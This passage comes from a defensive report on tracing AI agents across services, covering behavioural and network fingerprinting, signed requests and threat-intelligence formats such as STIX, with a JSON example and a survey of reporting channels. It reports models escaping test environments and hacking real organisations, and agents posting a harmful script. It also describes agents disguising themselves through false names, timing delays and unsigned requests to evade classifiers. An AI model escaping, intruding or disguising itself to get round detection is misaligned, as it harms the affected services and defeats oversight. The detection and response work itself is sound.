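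The classifier may have learned to recognise the machines the agents ran on. To check, Kang and colleagues removed the features most likely to identify the machine, including the JA3 and JA4 codes, the header order and the User-Agent. Average F1 fell from 0.74 to 0.71 for TLS and from 0.79 to 0.74 for headers, and the combined score stayed perfect. The comparison with humans on the network layers is still unreliable, because participants used the team's laptop to protect their privacy, so the "human" network fingerprint mostly describes that laptop.

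The perfect score for behaviour comes from one small site and one set of instructions. Some of the behavioural features record which pages the agent visited, and four agents skipped the same page every time. That pattern helps a classifier only in this setup. Kang and colleagues did not test the classifier on agents outside its training data, or on later versions of the agents it was trained on. They acknowledge that its performance may decline as the agents change.

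### Unfamiliar tasks, sites and agents

Other studies did change the conditions, and their scores were much lower. Wang and colleagues' classifier scored above 0.99 from behaviour when it was trained on all three of their tasks (booking a flight, shopping and posting on a forum). When they held one task back for testing, the score dropped to between 0.63 and 0.80. Adding technical details of the browser raised it to between 0.93 and 0.97. Those details identify an agent poorly by themselves, but they don't depend on the task.

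Lugoloobi and colleagues' scores for the model fell further:

| Test conditions | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Same task and same harness as in training | 0.73 to 0.79 |
| A different task on the same site | 0.41 to 0.56 |
| A different site | 0.26 to 0.30 |
| A different harness (six models, where guessing gives about 0.17) | 0.10 to 0.21 |

The paper's headline figure of 96% is for the most recognisable model on one set of tasks. Pooling examples from several tasks on one site brought the score back up to between 0.71 and 0.81, and pooling examples from both harnesses also helped. A wiki's operators can therefore train a decent classifier for their own visitors, but they can't rely on it to work on a code host. Two services comparing fingerprints do better to exchange the underlying features than the names their classifiers produced.

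How soon an answer arrives also matters during an incident. Lugoloobi and colleagues' classifier averaged 0.27 after 10 actions, 0.56 after 50 and 0.72 after 100. Kang and colleagues reached about 0.6 after only three requests, because the network layers are available from the start. A service can use an early guess of this quality to decide which provider to approach first, but it is too unreliable to justify blocking anyone.

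An agent is harder still to identify if the classifier wasn't trained on it. Lugoloobi and colleagues removed one model at a time from the training data and tested whether the classifier could flag it as unknown. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the classifier scored above 0.6 for most models and 0.84 for the best. Seed-2.0-Lite was the easiest model to identify when it was in the training data. When it was removed, the classifier repeatedly mistook it for one of the remaining models and scored below 0.5 on three of the four sets of tasks. A confident label therefore doesn't prove that the agent is one of the models the classifier was trained on.

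### Why two customers look alike

*AgentTrace* (2026) defines an agent as a model, its instructions, its tools and the software that runs the loop. The fingerprints above mostly identify the model and that software. Two customers who subscribe to the same product share both, and often the tools as well. Their instructions differ, but a service never sees those directly. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their method will treat two agents as one if they have the same underlying system and make decisions in the same way.

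If a code host and a forum both identify their visitor as Browser Use running the same model, they have established that the visitors used the same software. This match is weaker evidence of a common source the more people were running that software at the time, and a popular product may have thousands of users. The fingerprint is better at ruling links out. If the two services saw clearly different products, they probably did not see the same session, although one campaign can use several products.

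Features that don't reveal which agent product is running can still help to tell its customers apart. Wang and colleagues found that three agents (OpenAI's Atlas, Browser Use and Claude's extension) had exactly the same browser fingerprint, including screen size, when they ran on the same Mac. The fingerprint couldn't distinguish the products, but it may differ between two people running Claude's extension on different computers. It is of little use for separating customers when the maker runs the agent in its own data centre. Manus had the same browser fingerprint in 97% of its runs, and its customers would presumably all share it.

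### What separates one session from another

The best evidence for identifying a particular session is something the agent brought to it or made up during it. In the run that Pasquini and colleagues published, an agent using the model Kimi K3 had to name its client program and chose "netherby-recon". Netherby was part of the decoy's invented name, so the operator of a second service that recorded "netherby-recon" would have a strong reason to suspect a connection. The agent also wrote a log entry for one electrical substation and then sent the same entry for another, changing only the site name. A search for any of the entry's longer phrases would have found the copy, which a search for identical files would have missed.

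Accounts, access tokens and addresses that appear on two services are useful for the same reason, as the shared storage account was in July. So are tools the agent made for itself, such as a script with a peculiar mistake. An agent's saved notes can carry the same names into later sessions of a campaign. An unusual task can help too. If visitors to two services looked for the same obscure file within an hour of each other, the services have reason to compare records. A direct reference, such as a forum post containing the address of a paste-site page created only minutes earlier, is better than any of these.

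A string that looks unique to one agent may be one that models often produce. When decoys built by Pasquini and colleagues required a model name, 13 of the 15 models gave the same false answer at least once, a particular version of Claude that is no longer in service. An analyst who found that exact string on two services might well conclude that the same agent had used both. The ZZ prefixes in the two incidents of 2026 posed the same problem. A service can test a suspicious phrase by giving the same product a similar task a few times in a closed test environment. If the phrase comes up again, it is weak evidence of who sent the original.

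### Agents that sign their requests

An operator can also have its agent identify itself. The User-Agent header can't establish identity because anyone can put anything in it, and lists of approved IP addresses are awkward because so many agents run on rented machines. Web Bot Auth is a proposal to use digital signatures instead. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, by Meunier of Cloudflare and Major of Google (2026), describes the proposal in a draft dated 1 September. A working group at the IETF, the internet's main standards body, is still working on it.

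The scheme uses a pair of keys, one private and one public. The company behind the agent publishes the public key at a web address it controls. Its software signs each request with the private key and adds three headers, which contain the signature, a description of what the signature covers, and the address of the public key. The service fetches the public key once, uses it to check the signature, and keeps it for later requests.

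A valid signature proves that someone who holds a key published at that address signed the covered parts of the request. Meunier and Major say it does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless, or whether anyone authorised the request. The signature may cover little more than the required minimum, which includes the name of the site and an expiry time that the draft recommends setting no more than 24 hours ahead. Anyone who captures a request with only this minimum signed can reuse its signature on the same site, for a different page or with different text, until it expires. The signature covers the text of a post only if the sender adds a digest of that text. A service that may later rely on a signed post as evidence should save all three headers and the public key in use that day, because companies replace their keys and remove the old ones.

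Adoption of signed requests has started but is patchy. Castle, which sells bot detection, explains how to check the signatures on requests from OpenAI's Operator agent against a key that OpenAI publishes. An explainer titled *web-bot-auth* reports that Google is experimenting with signatures for one of its agents, and that Cloudflare, Amazon's web firewall and the hosting company Vercel can verify them. Akamai's *The new reality of automated traffic* states that its bot-management products also support the scheme. However, Wang and colleagues list Atlas, Browser Use, Comet and Skyvern as agents that do not take part. When they turned on Cloudflare's free bot controls for their test site, only one of the seven agents, Manus, was blocked. Manus is on Cloudflare's list of verified bots, so it was probably blocked because it had identified itself.

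Signing is voluntary, and Meunier and Major write that the scheme is for honest clients that want sites to recognise them. An operator can drop one address and set up another. Most web requests carry no signature, and the draft warns services not to infer anything from a missing one. Even an agent from a company that signs may send some requests unsigned. If it can run commands on a computer, it can send requests with an ordinary program such as curl, which has no access to the company's key.

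Signatures have the same weakness as fingerprints for linking sessions. Under the draft, the key would belong to the agent's provider, so two customers of one product would normally present the same identity. The draft also advises against signing information that would let others connect a client's activity across contexts. This protects users' privacy but leaves out the information an investigator would want. The scheme also gives sites no way to share their assessments of an agent with each other.

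### How fingerprints fail, and how to notice

A software update can make one agent look like two. ChatGPT Agent's browser fingerprint changed while Wang and colleagues were still collecting data, probably because OpenAI had changed the underlying system. The simplest safeguard is to run a few common agents against the service's own site every week or so and check that the classifier still identifies them correctly. Most of the effort in retraining goes into collecting new labelled runs. Lugoloobi and colleagues' classifier took about three seconds to retrain on all 14 models, and about a third of their data was enough to come close to its best score. A service should also date each fingerprint and keep the raw features behind it, so that it can reinterpret an old incident when it learns what a new version looks like.

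Shared infrastructure causes the opposite mistake, making different agents look like one. This may be happening when a single fingerprint suddenly covers a large share of traffic or appears on accounts doing unrelated things at the same moment. The service then needs evidence from another layer, or from one of the session traces above, before it treats those accounts as connected.

Disguise can produce either error. Someone who changes one layer often leaves the others alone, so a service can look for contradictions between layers. But contradictions also occur without any attempt to deceive. Wang and colleagues saw ChatGPT Agent report that it was running on a Mac while pasting with the keyboard shortcut for Windows and Linux. A mismatch is therefore a reason to look at a session more closely, but it doesn't show bad intent.

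Two experiments suggest how well a classifier can identify a deliberately disguised agent. Pasquini and colleagues told six models to give a false name whenever asked, and the models did so in 92% of runs. Identification by declared name fell from 95% to 8%, while identification by writing style fell only from 81% to 77%. The classifier had examples from all six models, but a service facing a new model would have none from that model. Lugoloobi and colleagues added random delays between actions, which greatly reduced the accuracy of a classifier trained on normal timing. A classifier retrained on delayed runs recovered most of its accuracy by relying more on what the agents did and less on when they did it. A service can retrain like this only if it has noticed the disguise and can reproduce it. During the first hours of an incident, it should therefore give more weight to reused accounts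 and text than to its classifier's label.

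## Describing the activity so that other services can search for it

After a service has recorded an agent's activity, it has to tell other services what to look for. The recipients keep different logs, did not see the incident and may have only an hour to spare. Two or three well-chosen traces in a format their software can read will help them more than a full account of the incident.

### Which traces to send

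A trace is useful to another service if it meets four conditions. The service must be able to search for it in logs it already keeps. The trace must be specific enough that a match is unlikely to be a coincidence. It must still be valid, because an address the agent used may be reassigned to someone else within a day. It must also be safe to disclose, which excludes working passwords and requires care with anything that identifies a customer.

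The table ranks five typical traces, best first, for a recipient the sender knows little about.

| Trace | Searchable? | Specific? | Valid for how long? | Safe to send? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual string the agent made up, such as a file name | Yes, if the recipient keeps text | Yes, unless models often produce it | Until publicity brings copies | Usually |
| Staging account where the agent keeps files | By its host, and by anyone with links to it | Yes, unless the login is public | Until the agent moves on | With care, since the owner may be innocent |
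| Stolen credential | Only where someone tried it or posted it | Very | Until its issuer replaces it, though old logs still hold it | Only to the issuer |
| Address range | Almost everywhere | No | Hours or days | Mostly, though a home address can identify a person |
| Sequence of tool calls | Rarely | No, it mostly identifies the product | Until the next software update | Yes |

The order depends on the recipient. A stolen credential is no use to a wiki that has never seen it, but the company that issued it can search for the exact credential and cancel it. This is why OpenAI alerted Hugging Face in July. Hashing or encrypting a credential first makes it safer to share more widely.

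IP addresses are the easiest traces to search for, but they are usually the first to go out of date. When a cloud customer shuts down a machine, such as an agent's short-lived sandbox, its address normally returns to the provider's pool, and another customer may have it within minutes. Home and mobile networks reassign addresses too. Sending the cloud provider's whole range avoids this problem, but the range matches far too much unrelated activity, as Microsoft Azure's would have done in the case of the German wiki. A sender should therefore give the exact address and the minutes during which the agent used it.

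Organisations currently share threat intelligence much too slowly to help link an agent's activity during an incident. *From Text to Actionable Intelligence* (Lekssays, Sencar and Yu, 2025) describes an earlier study of more than six million threat-intelligence records that public sources released over nine years. Producers typically shared URLs two to four days after an incident. Other kinds of record took between 43 and 109 days in the cases the study examined. More than 90% of the records were bare indicators, and none explained how one thing was connected to another. Private groups may do better than these public feeds.

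### How STIX works

The records in that study used Structured Threat Information Expression (STIX), a standard machine-readable format for threat intelligence. The US Department of Homeland Security contributed the original specification, and the current version, STIX 2.1, became a standard in June 2021 (OASIS, 2021).

A STIX file is a graph in text form, with objects as its points and relationships as the lines between them. Some objects hold facts about things such as files, addresses or user accounts. In OASIS's *STIX Version 2.1 Errata 01* (2025), these objects don't record who did something, when or why. That information goes in 19 other types of object, and a service describing an agent needs only a few of them. An identity represents a person or organisation, including the sender. A campaign groups related activity, an indicator holds a pattern to search for, and a note holds free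 text about other objects.

A relationship object links two objects and names the connection. For example, an indicator "indicates" a campaign, and a campaign "uses" a tool. Anyone can add a relationship and state how confident they are in it. A code host can therefore link its findings to a forum's campaign object without editing that object, which only the forum may change. If the forum decides it was wrong, it can permanently revoke the campaign object, and recipients can use the identifier to find the record to drop. A sighting is a special relationship that reports that someone has seen an object, such as an indicator, and how many times.

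Every STIX indicator needs a pattern and a start time. The example in EclecticIQ's *STIX 2.1 STIX Patterns* matches a particular URL or the domain it belongs to. Longer patterns can require several events in a given order and within a time limit, which would suit a sequence of tool calls. But a tool can meet the standard's basic level without supporting these longer patterns, so a sender in a hurry should keep to simple ones. The pattern field accepts other detection languages, and dogesec's *constructing stix indicator patterns* lists Sigma, Snort and YARA among them.

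The end time is optional, but an indicator without one never expires, so an address should always have an end time. After that time, the recipient should stop matching the address against new traffic but still search its old logs for the period when the agent had the address.

Confidence is a number from 0 to 100 showing how sure the creator is that its data are correct. If the creator leaves it out, the confidence is unspecified. Two services may mean different things by a score of 70, and the score isn't the probability that two records came from the same agent.

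### How far recipients may pass it on

A STIX object can also include a marking that specifies how recipients may share it. Most senders use the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), maintained by FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams.

| Label | Who may see the information |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who receive it |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
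| TLP:AMBER | The same people, and clients who need to know |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not the public |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

STIX 2.1 predates this set of labels. Its built-in markings have no AMBER+STRICT and use "white" for CLEAR, though an extension adds the newer labels.

TLP is a convention, and nothing technical enforces it. RED is a poor choice for an indicator that the sender wants others to search for, because the recipient would not be allowed to pass it to the colleague who runs the searches. AMBER usually suits an open incident, because it lets the recipient share the indicator with colleagues and warn customers who are at risk.

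### TAXII and MISP

TAXII, short for Trusted Automated Exchange of Intelligence Information, is a protocol for moving STIX between organisations. A TAXII server holds named collections of objects. A member's software connects to the server over the web, downloads everything added since it last connected, and can post its own objects if it has permission. STIX does not depend on TAXII, so a small forum can send STIX files by email instead.

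Full incident reports are harder to exchange this way than lists of indicators. *TAXII Collection Template Definitions* (2026), an OASIS post by a committee member, identifies the large number of linked objects that a report requires as a major hurdle. It suggests a template that a server could enforce and send to anyone who wants to submit a report.

MISP is a free, open-source platform for storing, comparing and exchanging threat intelligence. The Luxembourg response centre CIRCL leads its development. MISP has its own format but can import and export STIX. It stores information in "events", which contain attributes such as addresses and file names. When someone adds an attribute, MISP looks for the same value in the other events on that server, so a connection can appear without anybody searching for it. MISP doesn't search a service's own logs, so the service has to connect them to MISP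 or check them separately.

### A worked example

Suppose the script in the invented case from the first section was named tallowmere-fix.sh, and the agent saved a copy in its project on the code host shortly before posting on the forum at 14:30. The forum sends the code host the bundle below. Real identifiers contain long random strings, and real objects also carry a version number and creation times.

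```json
{
  "type": "bundle",
  "id": "bundle--1",
  "objects": [
    {
      "type": "identity",
      "id": "identity--forum",
      "name": "Home Server Forum"
    },
    {
      "type": "campaign",
      "id": "campaign--repair-script",
      "created_by_ref": "identity--forum",
      "name": "Home-server repair script",
      "description": "New account, probably an AI agent, urging members to run a script"
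    },
    {
      "type": "indicator",
      "id": "indicator--script-name",
      "created_by_ref": "identity--forum",
      "pattern": "[file:name = 'tallowmere-fix.sh']",
      "pattern_type": "stix",
      "valid_from": "2026-11-03T14:00:00Z",
      "valid_until": "2026-11-10T14:00:00Z",
      "confidence": 95,
      "object_marking_refs": ["marking-definition--tlp-amber"]
    },
    {
      "type": "relationship",
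      "id": "relationship--1",
      "created_by_ref": "identity--forum",
      "relationship_type": "indicates",
      "source_ref": "indicator--script-name",
      "target_ref": "campaign--repair-script",
      "confidence": 60
    }
  ]
}
```

OASIS defines a bundle as a container that conveys no context, so a recipient should not assume that two objects are connected because they arrived in one file. The identity object shows the code host who sent the information. The campaign object names the activity but not who is behind it. The indicator contains the file name to search for, the week in which a match is worth reporting, and a marking that lets the code host share the indicator internally and with affected customers.

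The relationship records that the file name points to the campaign. Its confidence is lower than the indicator's because the forum's operators saw the file name directly and are nearly certain of it, but a member who read the post could have copied the script to the code host in good faith. A match there would then have nothing to do with the agent.

The code host searches its files and sends back a sighting:

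```json
{
  "type": "sighting",
  "id": "sighting--1",
  "created_by_ref": "identity--code-host",
  "sighting_of_ref": "indicator--script-name",
  "where_sighted_refs": ["identity--code-host"],
  "first_seen": "2026-11-03T14:21:00Z",
  "last_seen": "2026-11-03T14:21:00Z",
  "count": 1
}
```

This sighting reports one file with that name, which someone saved at 14:21. The time matters most, because the file reached the code host nine minutes before the forum post, so whoever saved it can't have learned of it from the post. They could have found it on the paste site, though that is unlikely so soon. The sighting is good evidence of a single campaign but doesn't show that a single session did both things. It also leaves out the name of the code host's customer, which the two services can discuss separately if they need to. If the search had found nothing, the code host could have sent a sighting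 with a count of zero, so the forum would at least know that somebody had looked.

### Where STIX fits agents badly

The STIX object for whoever is responsible, the "threat actor", implies malicious intent. Its fields, which include goals, sophistication and motivation, don't fit an operator who meant no harm, such as the owner of the misconfigured price-monitoring agent. A service that records this operator as a threat actor accuses them of malice, and software at other companies may act on that accusation. The "campaign" object has a similar problem, because OASIS describes a campaign as a set of attacks. A "grouping" is safer when the harm may be accidental, because it records only that some objects share a context. OASIS suggests it for investigations still under way.

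The incident object has only a name, a description and the properties common to most objects. In a 2020 message on an OASIS mailing list, Bret Jordan, an editor of the standard, said the committee had been unable to settle what an incident object needed and had added the grouping object instead. A working group later published an extension that adds more detail. In *STIX Incident Core Extension now Live*, Mates hoped to see it included in a future version of the standard. Recipients benefit from the extension only if their software supports it.

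There is also no standard field for the model, the agent product, the session or the prompt. A sender can put this information in the nearest available place:

| Missing field | Nearest place in STIX 2.1 |
|---|---|
| Agent product | A "tool" object, which has a name and a version |
| Model | The tool's description, or a separate "software" object |
| Session identifier | An external reference, which can hold the number of a record in another system |
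| Prompt, or text the agent wrote | A note |

People can read these substitutes, but software has difficulty with them because each sender may choose a different one. The tool object is also meant for legitimate software that a threat actor uses. If the product's name comes from a fingerprint, the sender should add a confidence value to the "uses" relationship, since the classifier may be wrong.

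### Proposals to extend it to AI

Anyone can add fields to STIX by publishing an extension definition, which OASIS requires for all extensions. The OASIS committee seems to prefer extending existing objects to creating new types. *Implementation observation concerning STIX trust-score modelling* (Markkanen, 2026) proposed a new object for trust scores, and one respondent asked whether extending the existing "opinion" object would be enough. Fields for AI agents will probably also be added through extensions, if they are added at all.

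*Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending STIX and TAXII so that organisations can describe AI-specific threats, such as attempts to poison a model's training, through the systems they already use. The proposal is one paragraph long and defines no fields. The report's catalogue of 40 attack techniques and 112 variants is more immediately useful, because a STIX object can cite an entry in an outside catalogue by its identifier. A service could cite AISubtech-3.1.1, "Identity Obfuscation", for an agent that keeps changing its name. This would describe the behaviour consistently, but it would not help anyone recognise a particular agent.

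*Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) reviews what threat intelligence for AI should contain. It mainly covers attacks on AI systems, so the indicators it discusses include hashes of malicious model files and the names of the repositories that host them. It finds the available sources incomplete. The AI Incident Database, one of the best, covered 1,366 incidents in March 2026 and reliably records the date, the alleged deployer and the system involved, but its more detailed classifications are often blank. The reliable fields would not give a code host any trace of an agent's activity to search for.

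Krawczyk and colleagues' discussion of similarity hashing is more relevant to agents. Unlike an ordinary file hash, a similarity hash such as TLSH changes only a little when an agent alters one line of a script, so a service can find near copies by measuring the distance between two hashes. Krawczyk and colleagues want to apply the technique to models and datasets, but it comes from malware analysis and should work for agents' scripts as well. STIX can record TLSH hashes, but its patterns cannot measure the distance between them, so the recipient needs a separate program for that.

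### Warning another provider about an account

STIX suits a message to many services that may have seen the agent. The OpenID Shared Signals Framework, which the OpenID Foundation finalised in 2025, is a better choice when one service already knows which account is affected and which other service relies on it.

Suppose an agent uses a stolen login to get into a code host. The login comes from an identity provider, a company whose accounts people use to sign in to other sites. The code host (the receiver) has already arranged a stream of warnings from the identity provider (the transmitter) and agreed which events and accounts it covers. When the identity provider discovers the theft, it sends a short signed message naming the account, the event and the time. The code host checks the signature, finds the matching user and decides what to do, such as ending the user's sessions or asking for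 a new login. The exchange can take seconds.

Two companion standards define the events. RISC covers account events, such as a disabled account or a compromised credential, and CAEP covers session events, such as a revoked session or a change in a user's risk level. Neither has a standard event for reporting that an AI agent is using an account. Ending an account's sessions will also log out the account's owner.

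To use the framework, both services must have an agreement in place beforehand and recognise the same identifier, such as an email address. The paste site in the invented case could not have used it because its visitor had no account, and the forum could have used it only if the agent had signed in there through a shared provider. A STIX indicator is the better choice for the script's file name. Services may need both when a login is stolen, since the signal lets a service stop the account quickly and the indicators help others find out what the agent did with it.

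### Drafting STIX from a written report

Most services will have a written account of an incident before they have a STIX file. Lekssays and colleagues built AZERG, a tool that uses a language model to turn such reports into STIX in four steps, and a person can correct the output of each step before the next begins. They trained a small open model from Mistral and tested it on 11 full reports from security companies whose work was not in the training data.

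| Step | F1 | Errors to check for |
|---|---|---|
| Find the things worth recording | 0.84 | Missing organisations and tools; code mistaken for tools |
| Decide what type each one is | 0.88 | Tools confused with infrastructure or organisations |
| Find which pairs are related | 0.95 | Links missing for aliases, or attached to the wrong name |
| Name each relationship | 0.85 | "Uses" confused with "communicates with" or "targets" |

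In the first step, 91% of what the model extracted was correct, but it found only 79% of what it should have. It missed more than a quarter of the mentions of identities, a type that includes platforms such as GitHub. This is a serious weakness for agent incidents because the services it misses may be the ones that need a warning. The simplest check is to list every service the report mentions and make sure each has an object.

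A single mistake by the model can cause several errors. In one report, it mistook four strings in a sample of Python code for the names of tools, and a report on an agent is likely to contain a lot of code. Another report gave a group's main name and two aliases, but the model connected only the main name to the group's target and sponsors, which left six relationships missing. In a third, it attributed 13 vulnerabilities to a family of malware when the text attributed them to one variant. The same mistake in a report on an agent could attribute one session's actions to every session that used the product.

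The models in these tests are now old. GPT-4o, the strongest general model compared on the first step, scored only 0.63, and current models would probably do better. But some errors come from ambiguity in the text. A name such as VMware vSphere can refer to a program or to the system that runs it, and only the context shows which. AZERG also extracts addresses and hashes by their format before the model processes the text, so a person still has to confirm that each address belonged to the agent rather than its victim.

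## Choosing whom to tell: direct contact, ISACs and government

Once a service has a trace that others can search for, it has to decide who should receive it. In the invented case, the forum has a file name, a link to the paste site and the time of the agent's post. It can send these to the other services involved, the company it thinks runs the model, an information-sharing group, a national response team or the police, or it can publish them. A wider audience is more likely to include someone who has seen the agent, but the forum loses control of the information sooner.

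The table lists the channels in the order a responder would normally consider them. The speeds are rough estimates for an ordinary working day.

| Channel | Speed | Reach | Confidentiality | Who misses out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security contact of a service in the logs | Minutes to days, or no reply | One service | High | Services nobody has connected with the incident yet |
| Suspected model provider | Hours to days | All sessions on that provider's models | High | Victims of agents that run on the operator's own hardware |
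| Sector sharing group (ISAC) | Hours, for members | The group's members | High | Volunteer wikis, small hosts, other sectors |
| National response team | Hours to days | Many sectors, and teams in other countries | Usually high | Small cases that don't get an analyst's attention |
| Police | Days to months | Anyone a court order can reach | High, but the police control the timing | Victims of accidents, and of small losses |
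| The public | Immediate | Everyone, including the agent | None | Sites whose staff don't follow the news |

### Services in the logs and the model provider

A service that already appears in the logs is usually the best first contact. It can check one file or account in minutes, and the sender reveals the trace to only one party. Finding the right person is often the hard part. Many sites publish an address for security reports in a file called security.txt, whose format the IETF described in 2022. A responder who has only a network address can look it up in the public registries, which normally list an abuse contact for the organisation that holds it. For a cloud address, that contact is the cloud company, which then has to find its customer.

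The moderator of the German wiki could have used this route by sending a complaint with a few addresses and times to Microsoft, whose cloud most of the edits came from. The complaint might have reached OpenAI in early June, or it might have sat in a queue, because abuse desks receive a lot of spam and this looked like more of it. A volunteer site may have nobody on duty to read a message, in which case the best alternative is to contact the company that hosts the site.

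The suspected model provider is the next to contact, or the first if its logs may soon expire. The provider may also be the operator, as OpenAI was in both incidents of 2026, so the message should ask about the company's own tests as well as its customers. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and Meta also disclosed over the summer that their models had left test environments and hacked real organisations. Many of the companies' researchers think there may have been hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes. A service with no good fingerprint can reasonably send the same short message to several providers, as long as nothing in it would harm a customer if the guess is wrong.

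### How an ISAC works

An Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC) is a member organisation through which companies in one sector exchange threat intelligence. In 1998 the US government called on industries to set them up, and banks, hospitals, electricity companies and many others now have one. The natural choice for a code host or cloud provider is the IT-ISAC, which serves technology companies.

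An ISAC member submits an indicator through a website or an automatic connection, and can usually ask the ISAC to withhold its name. Analysts check the submission, remove details that would identify the sender, and compare it with what other members have sent. They then issue an alert with a sharing label such as TLP:AMBER. Members search their own logs and report any match to the analysts.

The most useful step for linking an agent's activity is when analysts compare submissions. Suppose a code host and a cloud provider each submit the same odd file name, and neither knows to contact the other. An analyst can see the overlap, ask both companies whether they want an introduction, and keep their names private until they agree.

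Anonymity makes the evidence harder to weigh. A recipient cannot easily tell whether two alerts describe two victims or one victim who reported twice, and has to send any questions through the analysts. Before treating a second alert as confirmation, the recipient should ask the centre whether the two alerts came from different members.

Most ISACs depend on membership fees, which often rise with a company's revenue. The MS-ISAC, which serves US state and local governments, began charging for membership after it lost its federal funding at the end of September 2025. A volunteer wiki has no budget for fees and doesn't belong to an obvious sector. The practical option for a small site is to ask a larger company that is already a member, such as its hosting provider, to submit the indicator on its behalf. A foreign service may also have difficulty joining, though some ISACs accept members from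 other countries.

### The planned AI-ISAC

The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed a centre to share information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure, meaning essential services such as energy and banking. The Department of Homeland Security was to lead it, with help from the Commerce Department's AI standards centre and the National Cyber Director's office in the White House. Even if the government had built the centre immediately, the plan might not have covered a paste site or a forum. That November, CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, called the plan an ambitious foundation and urged the government to strengthen its ability to respond to AI incidents.

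In July 2026, following an executive order in June, the US administration set up a coordination group for leading AI developers and providers of essential services. According to *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal, members share software vulnerabilities that AI systems have found, to avoid duplicating work. The group includes developers of open-source models, but the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, did not say which ones. Sharing vulnerabilities can prevent an intrusion, but it would not help a code host learn that the agent behind an account it suspended is also active on a forum.

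As of November 2026, responsibility for sharing information about incidents was still unsettled. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a May workshop with more than 400 participants. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the US government's current term for AI.) The announcement lists incident information sharing as future work, along with clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users.

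There is no sign that an AI-ISAC was operating in early December 2026, so a responder should not spend time trying to contact one.

### The Frontier Model Forum

AI developers do have a private arrangement. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. It announced in March 2025 that all its member companies had signed an agreement to share information about risks from the most advanced models. Slides from the May workshop, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), list what the members exchange:

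- Vulnerabilities in models, such as ways to get around their safeguards
- Threats, meaning attempts to gain access to models or manipulate them
- Capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as advanced hacking skills

An agent that misbehaves on somebody else's website doesn't fit this list well. The first two categories cover attacks on models, but the forum in the invented case is dealing with what a model does to others. The third might cover an agent with unusual hacking ability, but not an ordinary one that posts a harmful script. The slides give examples of each category but no actual cases, so they don't show how much the members have shared.

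The Frontier Model Forum could still be useful if a provider has found suspicious sessions and wants to know whether the same operator has accounts with its competitors. Only members can ask, so a service outside the group would have to persuade a member to raise the matter.

The slides also separate information sharing from incident reporting, which is a formal notice to an authority, and place the Forum outside mandatory reporting. They warn against information-sharing schemes that accidentally trigger reporting duties. The concern is sensible, because a company that fears its informal tip will count as an official admission may delay sharing it until its lawyers have reviewed it.

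### National response teams

Most countries have a national team that helps organisations respond to computer attacks. In the United States, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) does much of this work. A national team receives reports from many sectors and can contact its counterparts abroad, so it can notice connections that a single ISAC would miss.

CISA recently revised its online reporting form to help spot attacks that might be linked. The new questions use terms from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques (Pogorelec, 2026, *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked*). If two victims describe what they saw in the same terms, analysts can compare their reports more easily. CISA estimates that a report takes about 30 minutes to prepare and submit. Anyone can submit one without signing in, which makes this one of the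 few official channels open to a volunteer site. Signing in with a work email lets the sender track the report and follow up with CISA, which is probably worth the extra minute during an incident.

Technique names will be less useful for linking the activity of agents than that of human attackers, because different agents may make similar opening moves if they share a model and tools, as the runs by Balassone and colleagues suggest. The sender should therefore add the exact file names, account names and times.

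Reporting to CISA is voluntary for most organisations, but a planned rule would make it mandatory for critical infrastructure. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) gives the deadlines as 72 hours for a substantial incident and 24 hours for a ransom payment. Poireault's *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (2026) described the rule on 28 September as still pending, with key details uncertain. In the European Union, the NIS2 directive already requires many larger companies, including cloud providers, to send a first warning of a significant incident within 24 hours. National teams can pass these warnings to other affected member states. Most small companies are exempt, so these duties will produce reports from cloud providers but not from the small sites where an agent may have left the clearest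 traces.

Healey (2026), in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, wants policymakers to tie reporting rules to the public purposes they serve. If the purpose is to connect cases, the authority needs searchable details and staff to compare them, and a short deadline alone achieves little. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes requiring AI providers to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, so that the agency can coordinate emergency containment. Because that deadline runs from discovery, it would not have shortened the week OpenAI took after the July intrusion ended to find out that its own agents were responsible.

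### The US task force and the missing agency

President Trump announced a federal AI task force on 4 October 2026. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that it will coordinate the government's dealings with critical infrastructure, AI companies and civil society groups. The task force has since formed three subcommittees, including one on incident reporting and response, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026).

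At a meeting on 12 November, the task force discussed national standards for how AI developers report safety incidents, and ways to encourage infrastructure operators to disclose attacks without fear of legal consequences. Campus Technology's *U.S. AI Task Force Discusses Vendor Incident Reporting* (2026) reports that the meeting produced no new rule. Nobody has yet specified who must report, what would trigger a report or how soon it would be due. Meanwhile, the law that shields companies from liability for some kinds of information sharing is due to lapse on 11 December.

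CISA has been absent from public discussion of the task force. In *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026), Geller reports that experts worry the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without the agency. CISA is also missing from the July coordination group. According to Claims Journal, the June order gave that job to the Treasury, the National Cyber Director, the Defense Department and the National Security Agency (NSA).

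Reports about the same agent could end up in two places, which would make its activity harder to link. AI developers might tell the task force about an agent that got out of control, while the victims fill in CISA's form. If nobody compares the two sets of reports, the government will have both halves of an incident without knowing they are connected. CISA still works on the subject. It helped write the October guidance, and on 3 December *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) reported new defensive advice from the agency for government bodies and critical infrastructure. Until the task force opens its own reporting channel, a US victim should use CISA's.

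### The October 2026 guidance

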